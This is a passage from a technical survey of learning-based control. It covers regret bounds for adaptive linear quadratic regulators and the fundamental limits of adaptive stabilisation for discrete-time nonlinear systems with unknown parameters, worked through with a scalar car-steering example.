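The stuck driver is a harder case. All the data come from K = 0.5, so V_t⁻¹ is large in only one direction, and the bonus for a gain K is close to 0.8γ(K − 0.5)²x², where γ measures its strength. The modified average cost is then

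[1 + K² − 0.8γ(K − 0.5)²]σ² / [1 − (0.8 − 0.6K)²].

For every γ below 2, the minimum is still at K = 0.5, so the driver keeps using that gain. At γ = 2, all gains have the same modified cost. Above 2, the Riccati equation is useless because there is no minimum: the planner can collect an unlimited bonus by letting the state grow.

As a fallback for such cases, Bartos and colleagues derive a second bonus, c(‖x‖² + ‖u‖²), from the accuracy of the initial estimate alone. The planner then minimises the larger of the two modified costs. This problem has a minimum as long as c is smaller than every eigenvalue of Q and R, and a semidefinite program finds it.

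The condition on c requires a good initial estimate. For the car, even with the most favourable constants, the initial estimates of a and b must lie within a distance of about 0.1 of the true values. The stuck driver's estimates are 0.45 away, so the theorem does not cover that driver. The gain computed from the initial estimate must also stabilise the real system. The required accuracy does not depend on T, which is an advantage over OSLO. Bartos and colleagues claim the same advantage over LagLQ, whose required accuracy they put at order 1/log T, although Abeille and Lazaric state LagLQ's threshold without T.

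| Algorithm | What it solves at each update | What it needs at the start |
|---|---|---|
| OSLO | A semidefinite program | A stabilising controller and about √T steps of warm-up |
| LagLQ | Of order log(1/ε) Riccati equations | An estimate within a threshold set by the system |
| StabL | A non-convex search | Limits on the system's size and stability |
| IR-LQR | One Riccati equation, or a semidefinite program as fallback | An estimate within a threshold set by the system, whose gain stabilises it |

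Bartos and colleagues tested IR-LQR on controlling an aircraft's pitch angle and an unmanned aerial vehicle, with 40 runs of 200 steps each. They compared it with OSLO, LagLQ, certainty equivalence with probing noise, and Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible model at random and applies the best controller for that model. IR-LQR had the lowest median regret on both systems, though the methods performed comparably. They differed more clearly in computing time. All the methods updated their controllers about equally often, but each update took about ten times as long with OSLO and LagLQ as with the others.

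The tested version differed slightly from the one in the theorem. The constants in g_t are unknown in practice, so Bartos and colleagues chose the strength of the bonus by cross-validation, and they tuned the other methods too. Neither example needed the fallback, so the experiments support the simple Riccati version but provide little evidence about systems on which a learner gets stuck.

### Hidden states and safety limits

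When the learner sees only a noisy reading y = Cx + noise of the state x, the best controller estimates x with a Kalman filter, which combines past readings and inputs, and applies a linear gain to the estimate. Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Control and Regret Minimization in Linear Quadratic Gaussian (LQG) Setting*, extended optimism to this problem. Their algorithm, LQGOpt, uses least squares to predict each reading from a window of past readings and inputs, and converts the result into confidence sets for A, B, C and the filter. Its regret is of order √T, compared with T^(2/3) in earlier work for the same class of costs. But the system must be stable without any control, and the learner must start with a period of purely random inputs. Lale and colleagues also assume that the learner can find a model within 1/T of the lowest cost, but they give no efficient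 way to find one.

Safety limits fit the covariance program better. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic* (Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh, 2026) requires the state and input to stay within given limits at every step with a stated probability. If gusts have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, a driver might have to stay less than 1.2 metres to the right of the centre line with probability 99%, and likewise to the left. With Gaussian noise, this caps the variance of the position at 0.266 square metres, which is a linear constraint on Z. This cap raises the best gain from 0.618 to 0.754 and the average cost from 1.618σ² to 1.67σ².

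A learner that is optimistic about the dynamics could break such a limit on the real road. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore add the safety constraints to Cohen and colleagues' loosened program, solve it, and mix the resulting covariance with that of a controller known to be safe. The mix gives the optimistic solution as much weight as the constraints allow with a margin for model error. The learner is thus optimistic about cost and pessimistic about safety. The regret is of order √T. Earlier work on systems with several dimensions had regret of order T^(2/3), but it enforced a stricter kind of limit, which had to hold for every possible sequence of bounded disturbances. The algorithm must start with a stabilising controller that satisfies the limits with a margin.

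### Why planning stays solvable

OSLO, LagLQ, IR-LQR and the constrained algorithm all rely on the fact that, in a linear model, the least-squares uncertainty about the next state, zᵀV⁻¹z, is quadratic in the state and input, just as the cost is. A planner can therefore loosen a constraint, add an input or subtract a bonus in proportion to this uncertainty and still solve the new problem with a Riccati equation or a semidefinite program. For general nonlinear dynamics, the uncertainty and the value function need not be quadratic. Extra controls and bonuses can still make a planner optimistic, but the analyses typically assume a planning oracle, as Bartos and colleagues note.

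## How much regret linear control must pay, and whether optimism is needed, 2018–2026

Certainty equivalence with a little probing noise is much cruder than OSLO, LagLQ or IR-LQR. Between 2018 and 2020, a series of proofs showed that its regret also grows like √T, and that on most linear systems no learner can do better.

### Probing noise with a cautious controller

*Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2018) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for LQR with a high-probability guarantee of sublinear regret. The learner starts with a stabilising controller and works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. During each phase it adds Gaussian noise to the input, and at the end it fits A and B to that phase's data by least squares. It then chooses its next controller by minimising an upper bound on the cost over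 all models within the estimated error, which is close to the opposite of the optimistic rule. It does this with a semidefinite program whose size grows only like log T.

The regret is of order T^(2/3), which comes from balancing the cost added by the noise against the cost of model error. Noise with variance T^(−α) adds about T^(1−α) to the total cost and leaves least squares with a model error of about T^(−(1−α)/2). Dean and colleagues bound the excess cost per step by a multiple of this error, so the excess over T steps is at most about T^((1+α)/2). The two terms are equal at α = 1/3, where both are about T^(2/3).

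They also prove that expected regret is at least proportional to the total excitation in the direction that the data cover least. Their algorithm's noise schedule therefore makes regret of T^(2/3) unavoidable. The same result suggests that a learner with regret T^α cannot estimate the model with error below about T^(−α/2), so a learner with lower regret ends up with a less accurate model. After a million steps, this limit is about 0.01 for a regret of T^(2/3) and 0.03 for a regret of √T.

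In 500 simulated runs on a slightly unstable system with three state variables, the robust method, an optimistic method, Thompson sampling and certainty equivalence with noise all had similar regret. The robust method's controllers would have performed best if kept indefinitely, which matters to an engineer who wants to stop learning early. The optimistic and Thompson learners estimated A and B about as well without adding noise. Dean and colleagues suspect that changing controllers excites the system more than the theory can account for.

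### Small model errors cost very little

In 2019, Mania, Tu and Recht proved that the excess cost of certainty equivalence is proportional to the square of the model error, once the estimate is close enough to the truth. The cost is lowest at the best gain, so its slope there is zero, and a small error in the gain raises the cost roughly in proportion to the square of that error. For the car with a = b = 1 and noise of variance 1, a gain error of ΔK raises the cost by about 3.07(ΔK)² per second.

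Because the loss from a wrong model scales with the square of the model's error, it adds up to T·T^(−(1−α)) = T^α. This equals the loss from the noise, T^(1−α), at α = 1/2, and the regret falls to √T. Over a million seconds, random steering with variance t^(−1/3) at time t adds about 39,000 to the driver's loss, while variance t^(−1/2) adds about 5,200.

Mania, Tu and Recht assumed that the system is controllable. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, needed only that it be stabilisable. For noise of covariance I and suitably scaled costs, they prove that

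J(K̂, M⋆) − J⋆ ≤ 142‖P‖⁸(‖Â − A‖² + ‖B̂ − B‖²),

where K̂ is the best gain for the estimates  and B̂, and P solves the Riccati equation for the true system. The bound holds when both errors are below 1/(54‖P‖⁵). Their proof follows a straight line from the true model to the estimate. The rate at which P changes along the line has a limit that depends on P itself, so P cannot become infinite before a certain distance, which for the car is about 0.05. The constants are generous. For the car, the bound allows a loss of about 6,700 times the squared error and applies only to errors below 0.0017, while the actual loss for small errors is at most 2.3 times the squared error.

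Wang and Janson (2022), in *Rate-matching the regret lower-bound in the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics*, removed the remaining logarithmic factors from the regret bound. Their learner re-estimates the model at every step, adds noise whose variance shrinks like t^(−1/2), and switches to a known stabilising controller if the state or the gain becomes too large. Its regret is of order √T, and its model error is of order T^(−1/4).

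### Why no learner can beat the square root

Simchowitz and Foster disproved a conjecture by Faradonbeh and colleagues that logarithmic regret was possible. Their proof used the models that cannot be told apart under feedback. The conjecture was reasonable because the costs are strongly convex, which is enough for logarithmic regret in many simpler learning problems.

Suppose the car's true values are a = b = 1 and the driver steers close to the best gain, so the input is u = −0.618x + e, where e is the deviation from the best input. If the values were instead a = 1 + 0.618δ and b = 1 + δ, the next state would differ by δ(0.618x + u), which equals δe. The driver can therefore learn δ only from the deviations.

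Call the sum of e² over the whole drive the probing energy E. It adds 2.618E to the expected cost, the same price as for the random steering in the first section. With noise of variance 1, the driver's estimate of δ then has a variance of about 1/E. The best gain changes by 0.236 per unit of δ, so the remaining uncertainty costs about 3.07 × 0.236²/E = 0.17/E per second. If the driver does all the probing early on, the total is

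2.618E + 0.17T/E.

The regret is smallest when the probing energy E is 0.26√T, where it equals 1.34√T. For a drive of 10,000 seconds, the best probing energy is about 26, which is roughly 100 seconds of random steering with a standard deviation of 0.5. The regret is then about 134, compared with 486 for the stuck driver. Spreading the probing over the whole drive, with variance proportional to t^(−1/2), raises the factor from 1.34 to 1.89, but the driver does not need to know T in advance. The calculation leaves out the regret from learning the closed loop itself, which grows only like log T.

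A deviation adds the same regret whether it comes from added noise, a change of gain or an optimistic choice of model, so a better way of generating deviations cannot change the rate. Simchowitz and Foster made this rigorous by proving that, for every nondegenerate system and every learner, there is a system within a distance of order T^(−1/4) on which the learner's expected regret is at least of order √T.

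The same balance gives the dependence on dimension. With n state variables and m inputs, the models that share a closed loop differ by an n × m matrix, so the learner has nm hidden numbers to estimate. Probing with energy E in each input direction adds about mE to the regret, and the remaining estimation error adds about nmT/E. At E = √(nT), both terms are about m√(nT). Simchowitz and Foster prove upper and lower bounds of this order, up to logarithmic factors, for large T. For six state variables and two inputs, the factor m√n is 4.9, compared with 23 for the corresponding factor in Mania, Tu and Recht's bound.

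### What optimism may still save

Certainty equivalence with a small amount of added noise therefore achieves the same regret rate as the optimistic rule, without searching over models. This is specific to linear control. Simchowitz and Foster point out that random exploration gives a worse rate in bandits and can take exponentially long in finite systems. Undirected noise also fails in some nonlinear tasks. In a linear system, a random input at any state gives information about the same few matrix entries, and because the loss is quadratic, a rough estimate is enough.

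Optimism can still reduce regret by a constant factor. The optimistic driver of the first section had old data from a gain of 0.5 and switched to 0.645. This change adds steering of −0.145x, which separates the candidate models as well as random steering of variance 0.024 would. The random steering would add 0.063 per second to regret, while the new gain adds only 0.002 because it happens to lie close to the best one. The advantage fades as data from near the best gain accumulate, since telling the remaining models apart then requires deviations from the best gain, which add the full 2.618e² to regret.

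A more lasting reduction in regret is possible with several inputs, because random noise excites all of them, including any whose effect the learner does not need to know.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores by drawing a model at random instead of searching for the one with the lowest optimal cost. If the stuck driver draws a model from the line a − 0.5b = 0.5, any draw other than a = 0.8, b = 0.6 changes the gain, and the new data help separate a from b. However, the drawn model's optimal cost may exceed J⋆, and then the optimistic inequality used in the analysis fails.

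Abeille and Lazaric first proved a regret bound of order T^(2/3) for systems with one state variable and one input. In 2018 they improved it to √T for the same class of systems. Kargin and colleagues extended the √T rate to several dimensions in 2022 with an algorithm called TSAC.

Other bounds apply to regret averaged over a prior distribution of systems. Dean and colleagues note that one such proof, by Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári, turned out to be wrong. Another, by Ouyang, Gagrani and Jain, gives a √T bound but assumes that the best gain for each candidate model stabilises every other candidate. This assumption fails if a driver considers both a = b = 1 and a = 2, b = 0.5 possible, because the second model's best gain, 3.08, makes the first car swing out of control. Dean and colleagues knew of no practical way to check the condition for a given set of models.

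### Exploring through confusing instances

Radji and Maillard (2025), in *The Confusing Instance Principle for Online Linear Quadratic Control*, start from the argument behind Lai and Robbins's lower bound. For an option that looks inferior, the confusing instance is the model closest to the current estimate in which that option would be the best. In bandits, Minimum Empirical Divergence takes an option with probability proportional to exp(−nκ), where n is the number of times the learner has tried it and κ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence to its confusing instance. For the commuter with two roads, κ is 0.125 for the new road. The commuter would take that road again with probability 22% after 10 days on it, and 0.2% after 50 days with the same averages.

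For LQR, Radji and Maillard measure how quickly data collected under a gain K would distinguish two models. This rate depends only on how the models' closed loops differ under K. It is therefore zero for the true car and the stuck driver's model, although their best gains differ. Lai and Robbins's bound would require infinitely many trials when the rate is zero, which is consistent with the finding that logarithmic regret cannot be achieved.

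Finding the closest confusing instance is NP-hard in general, so MED-LQ approximates it. Whenever det V_t has doubled, the learner makes 128 copies of its estimate, each with one matrix entry changed at random. It discards copies that fail a stability test or whose best gain is too similar to the current one. For each remaining copy, it searches along the line from the estimate toward the copy for the point where the copy's gain becomes as good as the current gain. The closer this point is to the estimate in divergence, the more weight the copy receives. The learner then averages the changes using these weights and applies the best gain for the resulting model.

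Radji and Maillard tested MED-LQ on systems with between 2 and 10 dimensions, including a Boeing 747, an unmanned aerial vehicle and several industrial benchmarks. When every method began with a stabilising controller and 50 steps of data, MED-LQ was more efficient than the 2011 optimistic algorithm in most cases and better than Thompson sampling. When the learners started with no knowledge of the system, MED-LQ did at least as well as StabL on every system but one, while TSAC sometimes found no stabilising controller in 10,000 draws. The optimistic methods used projected gradient descent to search for a model, so MED-LQ was compared with an approximate version of optimism. MED-LQ has no regret bound, and proving one would require showing that the random changes are large enough, and improve the controller often enough, for learning to continue.

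### When logarithmic regret is possible

A driver who knows neither a nor b has to incur regret of 1.34√T, because data collected under a good, nearly constant gain K identify only the closed-loop coefficient a − bK, not a and b separately. If the driver already knows b, they can work out a from that coefficient under any gain, and the ordinary noise provides all the data needed. The squared error in a then falls like 1/t, and the regret is about 1.8 log T, or 17 after 10,000 seconds. If the driver knows a instead, they can work out b as long as K is not zero, and the regret is about 0.5 log T.

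Cassel, Cohen and Koren proved regret bounds of order log² T in 2020 for systems in which the learner knows A or B. Jedra and Proutiere reduced this to log T in 2022, given a stabilising controller. When only A is known, they require the best gain K to have full row rank, which means that the best controller varies every combination of inputs.

Suppose the car has a second control, such as braking harder on one side, with an unknown effect b₂ close to zero. If b₂ = 0, the best driver never uses it and so never learns b₂. If b₂ is slightly positive, the driver should use it, with a gain of about 0.618b₂. Ziemann and Sandberg (2021) called a best controller uninformative when its data carry no information about some change in the parameters that alters the best gain to first order. For systems with a known A, they proved that an uninformative best controller forces regret of order √T. They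 left open whether logarithmic regret is always possible when the best controller is informative.

### Controller identifiability

*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, September 2026) answers this question for systems near a known one and extends it to the case where A and B are both uncertain. A and B depend linearly on a list of unknown parameters, and the true parameters lie within a distance of order T^(−1/4) of a nominal system that the learner knows. At this distance the nominal system's gain is off by about T^(−1/4), so applying it without learning already gives regret of order √T. Liu asks when learning can achieve lower regret.

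A change in the parameters is invisible if it leaves the closed loop unchanged under the nominal system's best gain K. If it changes A by A′ and B by B′, this means A′ − B′K = 0. Controller identifiability holds if no invisible change alters the best gain to first order. Under mild conditions on the noise, the smallest worst-case regret of any learner over this neighbourhood is then

- bounded, if no change at all alters the best gain to first order,
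- of order log T, if some change does, but no invisible one,
- of order √T, if some invisible change does.

For the scalar system with both a and b unknown, the invisible change raises a by K for each unit that it raises b. By Liu's derivative formula, the best gain changes at the rate P(a − bK)/(1 + b²P) along this change. For a = b = 1 the rate is 0.236, so identifiability fails and √T regret is unavoidable. The rate is zero only if a = 0.

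| Nominal car | Unknown | Effect of an invisible change on the best gain | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | a and b | 0.236 per unit of b | √T |
| a = 1, b = 1 | only a, or only b | there is no invisible change | log T |
| a = 0, b = 1 | a and b | none | log T |
| a = 0, b = 0 | a and b | none, and no other change has an effect either | bounded |

The best gain is zero for every car with a = 0, but the two rows for such cars hold only in the shrinking neighbourhood, because any fixed interval around a = 0 also contains cars with a ≠ 0, for which regret grows as √T. When A is invertible and identifiability holds, as in the second row, logarithmic regret extends to a small fixed neighbourhood.

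The √T lower bound comes from writing the car's energy balance as an inequality. Let R be the learner's average regret over a suitable set of nearby systems. The information about an invisible change is then at most of order R + √T, where the √T comes from the small differences between the systems' best gains. The loss from not knowing the change is therefore at least of order T/(R + √T). R must be at least as large as this loss, up to constants, so it is at least of order √T.

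For the logarithmic case, Liu uses a form of certainty equivalence without probing noise, in which the learner estimates only the visible part of the parameters. Each phase is twice as long as the previous one, and the squared gain error is inversely proportional to the length of the previous phase. Each of the about log T phases therefore adds about the same amount of regret.

One of Liu's examples shows how wasteful undirected noise can be. The system has a second input that affects only a second state, and that state does not depend on its previous value: y' = b₂u₂ + w. The best choice is u₂ = 0 for every b₂, and logarithmic regret is possible without learning b₂. With b₂ = 1, random input on u₂ with variance t^(−1/2) would add about 400 to the regret over 10,000 steps and teach the learner nothing useful. The optimistic rule avoids this added regret because u₂ is zero under the best gain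 of every candidate model.

### Systems with noisy readings

Two months later, Liu (2026), in *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets*, classified systems in which the learner sees only noisy readings of the state. The learner knows a bounded set of possible models, which stays fixed as T grows, but may not know the strength of the noise. In this setting, the worst-case regret over the set can grow at rates other than log T and √T.

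The classification compares pairs of models using three squared differences. L is the difference between their best control laws. D is the difference in the statistics of the prediction errors when the learner applies the first model's best law to both, and it measures what the learner finds out without probing. U is the difference in how the two systems respond to inputs, and it measures what the learner can find out by probing.

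If all models share the same best law, regret is bounded. If some pair has different best laws but D = U = 0, no data can ever separate them and regret is linear. In all other cases, let ρ ≥ 1 be the smallest exponent for which some constant c > 0 satisfies

D + L·U ≥ c·L^ρ

for all pairs of models with similar input responses. Regret is then of order log T if ρ = 1 and of order T^(1−1/ρ) if ρ > 1.

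The exponent comes from comparing two models with different best laws. Using the wrong law loses about L per step, or TL over T steps, so it is worth accepting up to TL of extra loss from probing. If probing gives information U per unit of loss and ordinary data give D per step, the learner gets about T(D + L·U) in total. It cannot tell the models apart if this is less than about 1. In the hardest pairs D + L·U is about L^ρ, so the learner reaches this limit when L is about T^(−1/ρ), and the loss TL is then T^(1−1/ρ). For the fully observed car, an invisible change δ has D = 0, while L and U are both proportional to δ². L·U is therefore proportional to L², which gives ρ = 2 and the familiar √T.

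Linear regret can occur when the cost depends on something the learner never sees. In Liu's example, the learner sees a noisy reading y of a quantity z and must keep a second, unseen quantity h small, where h' = θz + u + w. The best input is −θy/4, but the readings do not depend on θ. If the cost depends only on the readings and the inputs, with known positive weights, the regret exponent is at most 1/2, so linear regret is impossible.

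The exponent is always rational, and a finite procedure can compute it before any data arrive if exact algebraic numbers specify the model set and costs. The learner that attains these rates combines model estimates with bounded random probes. It sends short pulses to roughly identify the system, and starts again with larger pulses if the readings grow too large, so it does not need one controller that stabilises every model. The pulses and restarts add at most order log T to the regret.

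Liu also gives a system with regret of order T^(1/3). In this system, z is pure noise and the controlled quantity r follows r' = az + bu + w, with a close to 0 and b close to 1. The learner sees noisy readings of both z and r. Compare the models a = 0.08, b = 1 and a = 0.0832, b = 1.08. Their best control laws set u to −0.0200 and −0.0207 times the reading of z, respectively. Under the first law, both models predict the same average response of r to that reading. If the system were fully observed, such a match would keep the learner from telling the models apart. Here, however, the part of z that the reading misses adds a variance of a²/2 to r, which is 0.0032 in the first model and 0.0035 in the second. Given enough data, the learner can detect this difference without probing. For pairs of this kind with a of size s, L shrinks like s⁴ and D + L·U like s⁶, so ρ = 3/2 and the exponent is 1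 − 2/3 = 1/3.

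## Nonlinear systems that no controller can learn to stabilise, 1997–2006

The regret bounds for linear systems all require the state to stay bounded while the learner is still uncertain. Linear dynamics make this possible because a stable closed loop shrinks large deviations in the same proportion as small ones. In 1997 Lei Guo proved that for some nonlinear systems with only one unknown parameter, no controller can guarantee that the state stays bounded.

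### One unknown number

Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, describes the system

x' = θf(x) + u + w,

where x and u are single numbers, w is Gaussian noise, f is a known function and θ is the only unknown. For large x, f grows like the b-th power of x. A car would behave like this on a road whose camber steepens away from the centre line, so that the sideways pull is θ times a known power of the distance. (Known terms, such as the car's present position, drop out because the input can cancel them.)

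The model is linear in θ, so least squares can estimate θ as it does for LQR. If θ were known, the control u = −θf(x) would leave x' = w. When the cost is x² alone, this control is optimal, and its expected cost per second is σ², the noise variance.

If b is below 4, certainty equivalence, which uses the least-squares estimate in place of θ, does almost as well. It keeps the system stable, and the squared differences between the state and the pure noise add up to only order log T. LQR regret also grows logarithmically when, as here, the learner knows the input coefficient.

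A feedback law here means any rule that computes u from the states observed so far. If b is 4 or more, then under every feedback law |x| has a positive probability of tending to infinity faster than exponentially.

### Where the number 4 comes from

Li and Xie, in *On Robust Stability of Discrete-Time Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, proved the same threshold for bounded noise, using a simpler controller. If the noise never exceeds 1 in size, each past step i gives an estimate of θ, (x_{i+1} − u_i)/f(x_i), with an error of at most 1/|f(x_i)|. The controller uses only the estimate from the largest past state, which is the most accurate.

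While the state is growing, the largest state with a known successor is x_{t−1}. The driver therefore knows θ to within 1/|x_{t−1}|ᵇ, and the pull at x_t multiplies this error by |x_t|ᵇ:

|x_{t+1}| ≤ |x_t|ᵇ/|x_{t−1}|ᵇ + 1.

Write l_t for the logarithm of |x_t| and ignore the added 1. In the worst case,

l_{t+1} = b(l_t − l_{t−1}).

A large state improves the next estimate, but first it multiplies the error in the current one. The table shows the recursion starting from a deviation of 10, with θ = 1 and no control on the first step.

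| Step | b = 3 | b = 4 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10³ | 10⁴ | 10⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 10¹² | 10²⁰ |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 10³² | 10⁷⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁹ | 10⁸⁰ | 10²⁷⁵ |
| 5 | 1 | 10¹⁹² | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ |

With b = 5, the controller has an estimate of θ accurate to within 0.00001 after one step. But the nonlinear term is now θ·10²⁵, so the input can miss it by as much as 10²⁰. With b = 3, the growth slows, and the state at step 4 is no larger than at step 3. The estimate from step 3 is then accurate enough to cancel the nonlinear term.

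Steady growth, in which l is multiplied by the same factor z at every step, requires z² − bz + b = 0. The solutions are

z = [b ± √(b² − 4b)]/2,

and they are real exactly when b is at least 4. For b = 5 the larger one is 3.62, so the number of digits in the state eventually grows 3.62-fold per step. Below 4 the solutions are complex. The logarithm then oscillates, so it must turn downwards at some point.

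That point can come very late. With b = 3.9, the same recursion climbs to about 10^187,000 at step 17 and returns to the size of the noise at step 19. A system below the threshold can therefore be stable and still have an extremely high cost.

### Why a better controller does not help

The recursion describes only one controller, so to show that all others also fail when b ≥ 4, Li and Xie construct a bad case for any given feedback law. After the controller has seen x_t, every θ in an interval of length at least 1/|x_{t−1}|ᵇ still fits the data. The pull at x_t varies by at least |x_t|ᵇ/|x_{t−1}|ᵇ across this interval, and a single input can cancel only one of its possible values. Even the best input, which cancels the middle value, leaves an error of at least a quarter of the variation on a subinterval at least a quarter as long as the whole.

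Li and Xie keep only the values of θ in that part and repeat the argument at the next step. The intervals are nested, so some θ belongs to all of them, and some bounded noise sequence produces the observed states. If the first state is large enough, each later state exceeds the previous one raised to the power √b. The argument holds for any input at any step, so choosing inputs to learn θ cannot help.

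This result depends on noise. Without noise, the controller can determine θ exactly after one step and then cancel the term containing it, whatever the growth rate b. Li and Xie mention a 1994 controller that stabilises the noise-free system for every b. By their theorem, that controller cannot guarantee stability under bounded noise when b ≥ 4.

Guo notes that the system becomes unstable even though the parameter estimates converge to the true θ. The estimation error shrinks at every step, but f(x) grows faster than the error shrinks.

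### Consequences for regret

When b ≥ 4, for any algorithm there are values of θ for which the state diverges with positive probability, while a controller that knows θ incurs a cost of σ² per second. Therefore no algorithm, optimistic or not, can have a sublinear regret bound that holds for every θ with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

Much of the 2011 proof for LQR still works on this system. The self-normalised bound gives a valid confidence set because the model is linear in θ. The optimistic inequality also holds, but it is of no use here. Every θ has the same optimal cost, σ², so the optimistic rule gives no basis for choosing between candidates.

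The 2011 proof fails at the log-determinant argument. This argument bounds the sum of the squared uncertainties by a multiple of log det V, and in Guo's system V contains the squares of f(x). For b = 5, the state at step 5 in the table is enough on its own to raise log det V to about 23,000, so the bound is useless for a run of that length. The proof also requires prediction errors to grow more slowly than the state, but in Guo's system the error at each step is larger than the state.

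### Several unknown coefficients

Suppose now that the pull is a sum of p known powers, θ₁x^{b₁} + … + θ_p x^{b_p}, with b₁ the largest exponent and all coefficients unknown. To separate p coefficients the learner needs p past states, so it must also rely on older and smaller ones. The recursion becomes

l_{t+1} = b₁(l_t − l_{t−1}) + b₂(l_{t−1} − l_{t−2}) + … + b_p(l_{t−p+1} − l_{t−p}),

and steady growth by a factor z now depends on the polynomial

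P(z) = z^{p+1} − b₁z^p + (b₁ − b₂)z^{p−1} + … + (b_{p−1} − b_p)z + b_p.

If P is negative anywhere between 1 and b₁, no feedback law stabilises the system, as Guo reports for Gaussian noise. Li, Xie and Guo (2006), in *A polynomial criterion for adaptive stabilizability of discrete-time nonlinear systems*, proved for bounded noise that the polynomial gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. The criterion is easy to apply to ordinary polynomials:

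| Powers with unknown coefficients | Lowest value of P between 1 and b₁ | Can feedback stabilise the system? |
|---|---|---|
| x² and x | 1 | yes |
| x³ | 0.75 | yes |
| x³ and x | 0.62 | yes |
| x³ and x² | −0.09 | no |
| x³, x² and x | −1.04 | no |

A controller can therefore stabilise a system with an unknown cubic term, but not one with unknown cubic and quadratic terms together. Guo adds that whenever the largest exponent is above 1, a system with enough unknown terms can be impossible for any feedback law to stabilise. A controller that knows only that f grows no faster than |x|^1.1, for example, has no general guarantee of stability.

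Liu and Li (2020), in *Stabilizability Theorems on Discrete-time Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*, proved that certainty equivalence stabilises any system whose terms grow no faster than powers that satisfy the criterion, even if the terms are not exact powers themselves. One of their examples has the terms x² cos x and x sin x, whose graphs cross infinitely often. The squared error of the estimates falls like (log t)/t.

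### An unknown input coefficient or exponent

In LQR, a learner that must also learn the input coefficient generally has regret of order √T instead of log T. In Guo's system, not knowing this coefficient reduces the range of b for which any feedback can stabilise the system. Li and Guo, in *A New Critical Case for Adaptive Nonlinear Stabilization*, replace u by gu with g unknown and prove that the threshold on b falls from 4 to 3. Their recursion is l_{t+1} = (b + 1)(l_t − l_{t−1}), so b + 1 must be below 4.

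*A Polynomial Criterion for Adaptive Stabilization of Discrete-Time Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, October 2026) extended this result to several powers with Gaussian noise. When the system passes a similar polynomial test, Liu's controller brings the average cost down to σ². The sum of squared differences between the state and the noise is at most of order T/(log T)², which is sublinear but far above √T.

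The controller identifies the system by sending a series of increasingly large pulses. For a single power it needs at least 73 pulses per stage, and the first pulse has a size of at least 3²⁹², or about 10¹³⁹. Later stages last so long that the pulses no longer affect the average. The controller could not be used in practice, but the theorem settles what feedback can do in principle.

A month earlier, Liu (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, considered a learner that knows the input coefficient but neither θ nor b. At any one state, a change in θ can have the same effect as a change in b, so the learner needs two past states to tell them apart. The recursion becomes l_{t+1} = b(l_t − l_{t−2}), and growth by a factor z is possible if b is at least z³/(z² − 1). The minimum of this expression, at z = √3, gives a threshold of 3√3/2, or about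 2.60.

The threshold stays at 4 if b belongs to a known finite list. For instance, feedback can stabilise the system if b is either 3 or 3.01, but not if b can be any value between 3 and 3.01. Later work extended the result for Kumar's cost-biased estimator from finite lists to a continuum of models, but Liu's theorem rules out such an extension here.

### An unknown function

Xie and Guo (2000), in *How much Uncertainty can be Dealt with by Feedback?*, drop the known formula altogether. In their system, x' = f(x) + u + w, the learner knows only that

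|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| + c

for all x and y. The number L limits how steep f can be over long distances, and the constant c allows for jumps. With bounded noise, one feedback law keeps the state bounded for every such f if L is below 3/2 + √2, about 2.91. At or above this value, every feedback law fails for some f in the class.

Their controller predicts f(x_t) from the nearest state visited earlier. Apart from noise and jumps, the error is at most L times the distance between that state and x_t. The controller then steers the state toward the middle of the range visited so far, because it can predict f more accurately near earlier states.

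Suppose that x_t lies a distance d_t outside the earlier range, and let D_t be the width of the range once it includes x_t. In the worst case the next state misses the middle by L·d_t, so it lands outside the range by

d_{t+1} = L·d_t − D_t/2.

Subtracting the same equation for the previous step, and using D_t = D_{t−1} + d_t, gives

d_{t+1} = (L + ½)d_t − L·d_{t−1}.

Steady growth requires z² − (L + ½)z + L = 0. For L above 1, this has real solutions exactly when L + ½ ≥ 2√L, which means L ≥ 3/2 + √2. Starting from two states one unit apart, L = 2 gives distances of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.38, after which the state lands inside the old range. With L = 3, the distances are 1, 2.5, 5.75, 12.6 and 26.9, and they eventually double at every step.

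To prove that no other law does better, Xie and Guo choose the values of f one at a time, as the states appear, so that each new state lands as far outside the range as L allows. They complete the function by joining these values with straight lines.

No such limit exists for linear dynamics. If f(x) = ax, a learner can handle a slope of 3 or 300, because a few steps reveal f everywhere. Under the Lipschitz condition alone, a growing state keeps leaving the region where the learner knows f. If the learner can also work out f(−x) from f(x), the threshold rises to 4, because the largest deviations then follow Guo's recursion with L in place of b.

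Systems are harder to stabilise when f depends on more past states. An inequality in Guo's survey shows that no feedback law works for L of about 1.80 or more if f depends on the last two states, or about 1.41 or more if it depends on the last three. The survey leaves open whether feedback works below these values. *A Game-Theoretic Characterization of Feedback Capability for Fully Coupled Vector-Valued Nonparametric Systems* (2026) studies the same question for multidimensional states.

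### Where these limits do not apply

All of these theorems concern controllers that act only at discrete time steps. Li and Xie point out that in continuous time, a nonlinear damping controller can stabilise the counterpart of Guo's system for any growth rate. Its corrective input grows faster than the destabilising term and takes effect before the state has moved far, whereas the same input applied at discrete steps would overshoot.

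How often the controller acts therefore matters. Guo's survey considers a continuous-time system whose dynamics include an unknown term of size at most L|x| + c. The controller measures the state every h seconds and holds the input constant in between. Feedback can stabilise every such system if Lh is below log 4, about 1.39, but no feedback law can stabilise them all if Lh is above 7.53. If L is 1 per second, measuring every second is often enough, but measuring every eight seconds is not.

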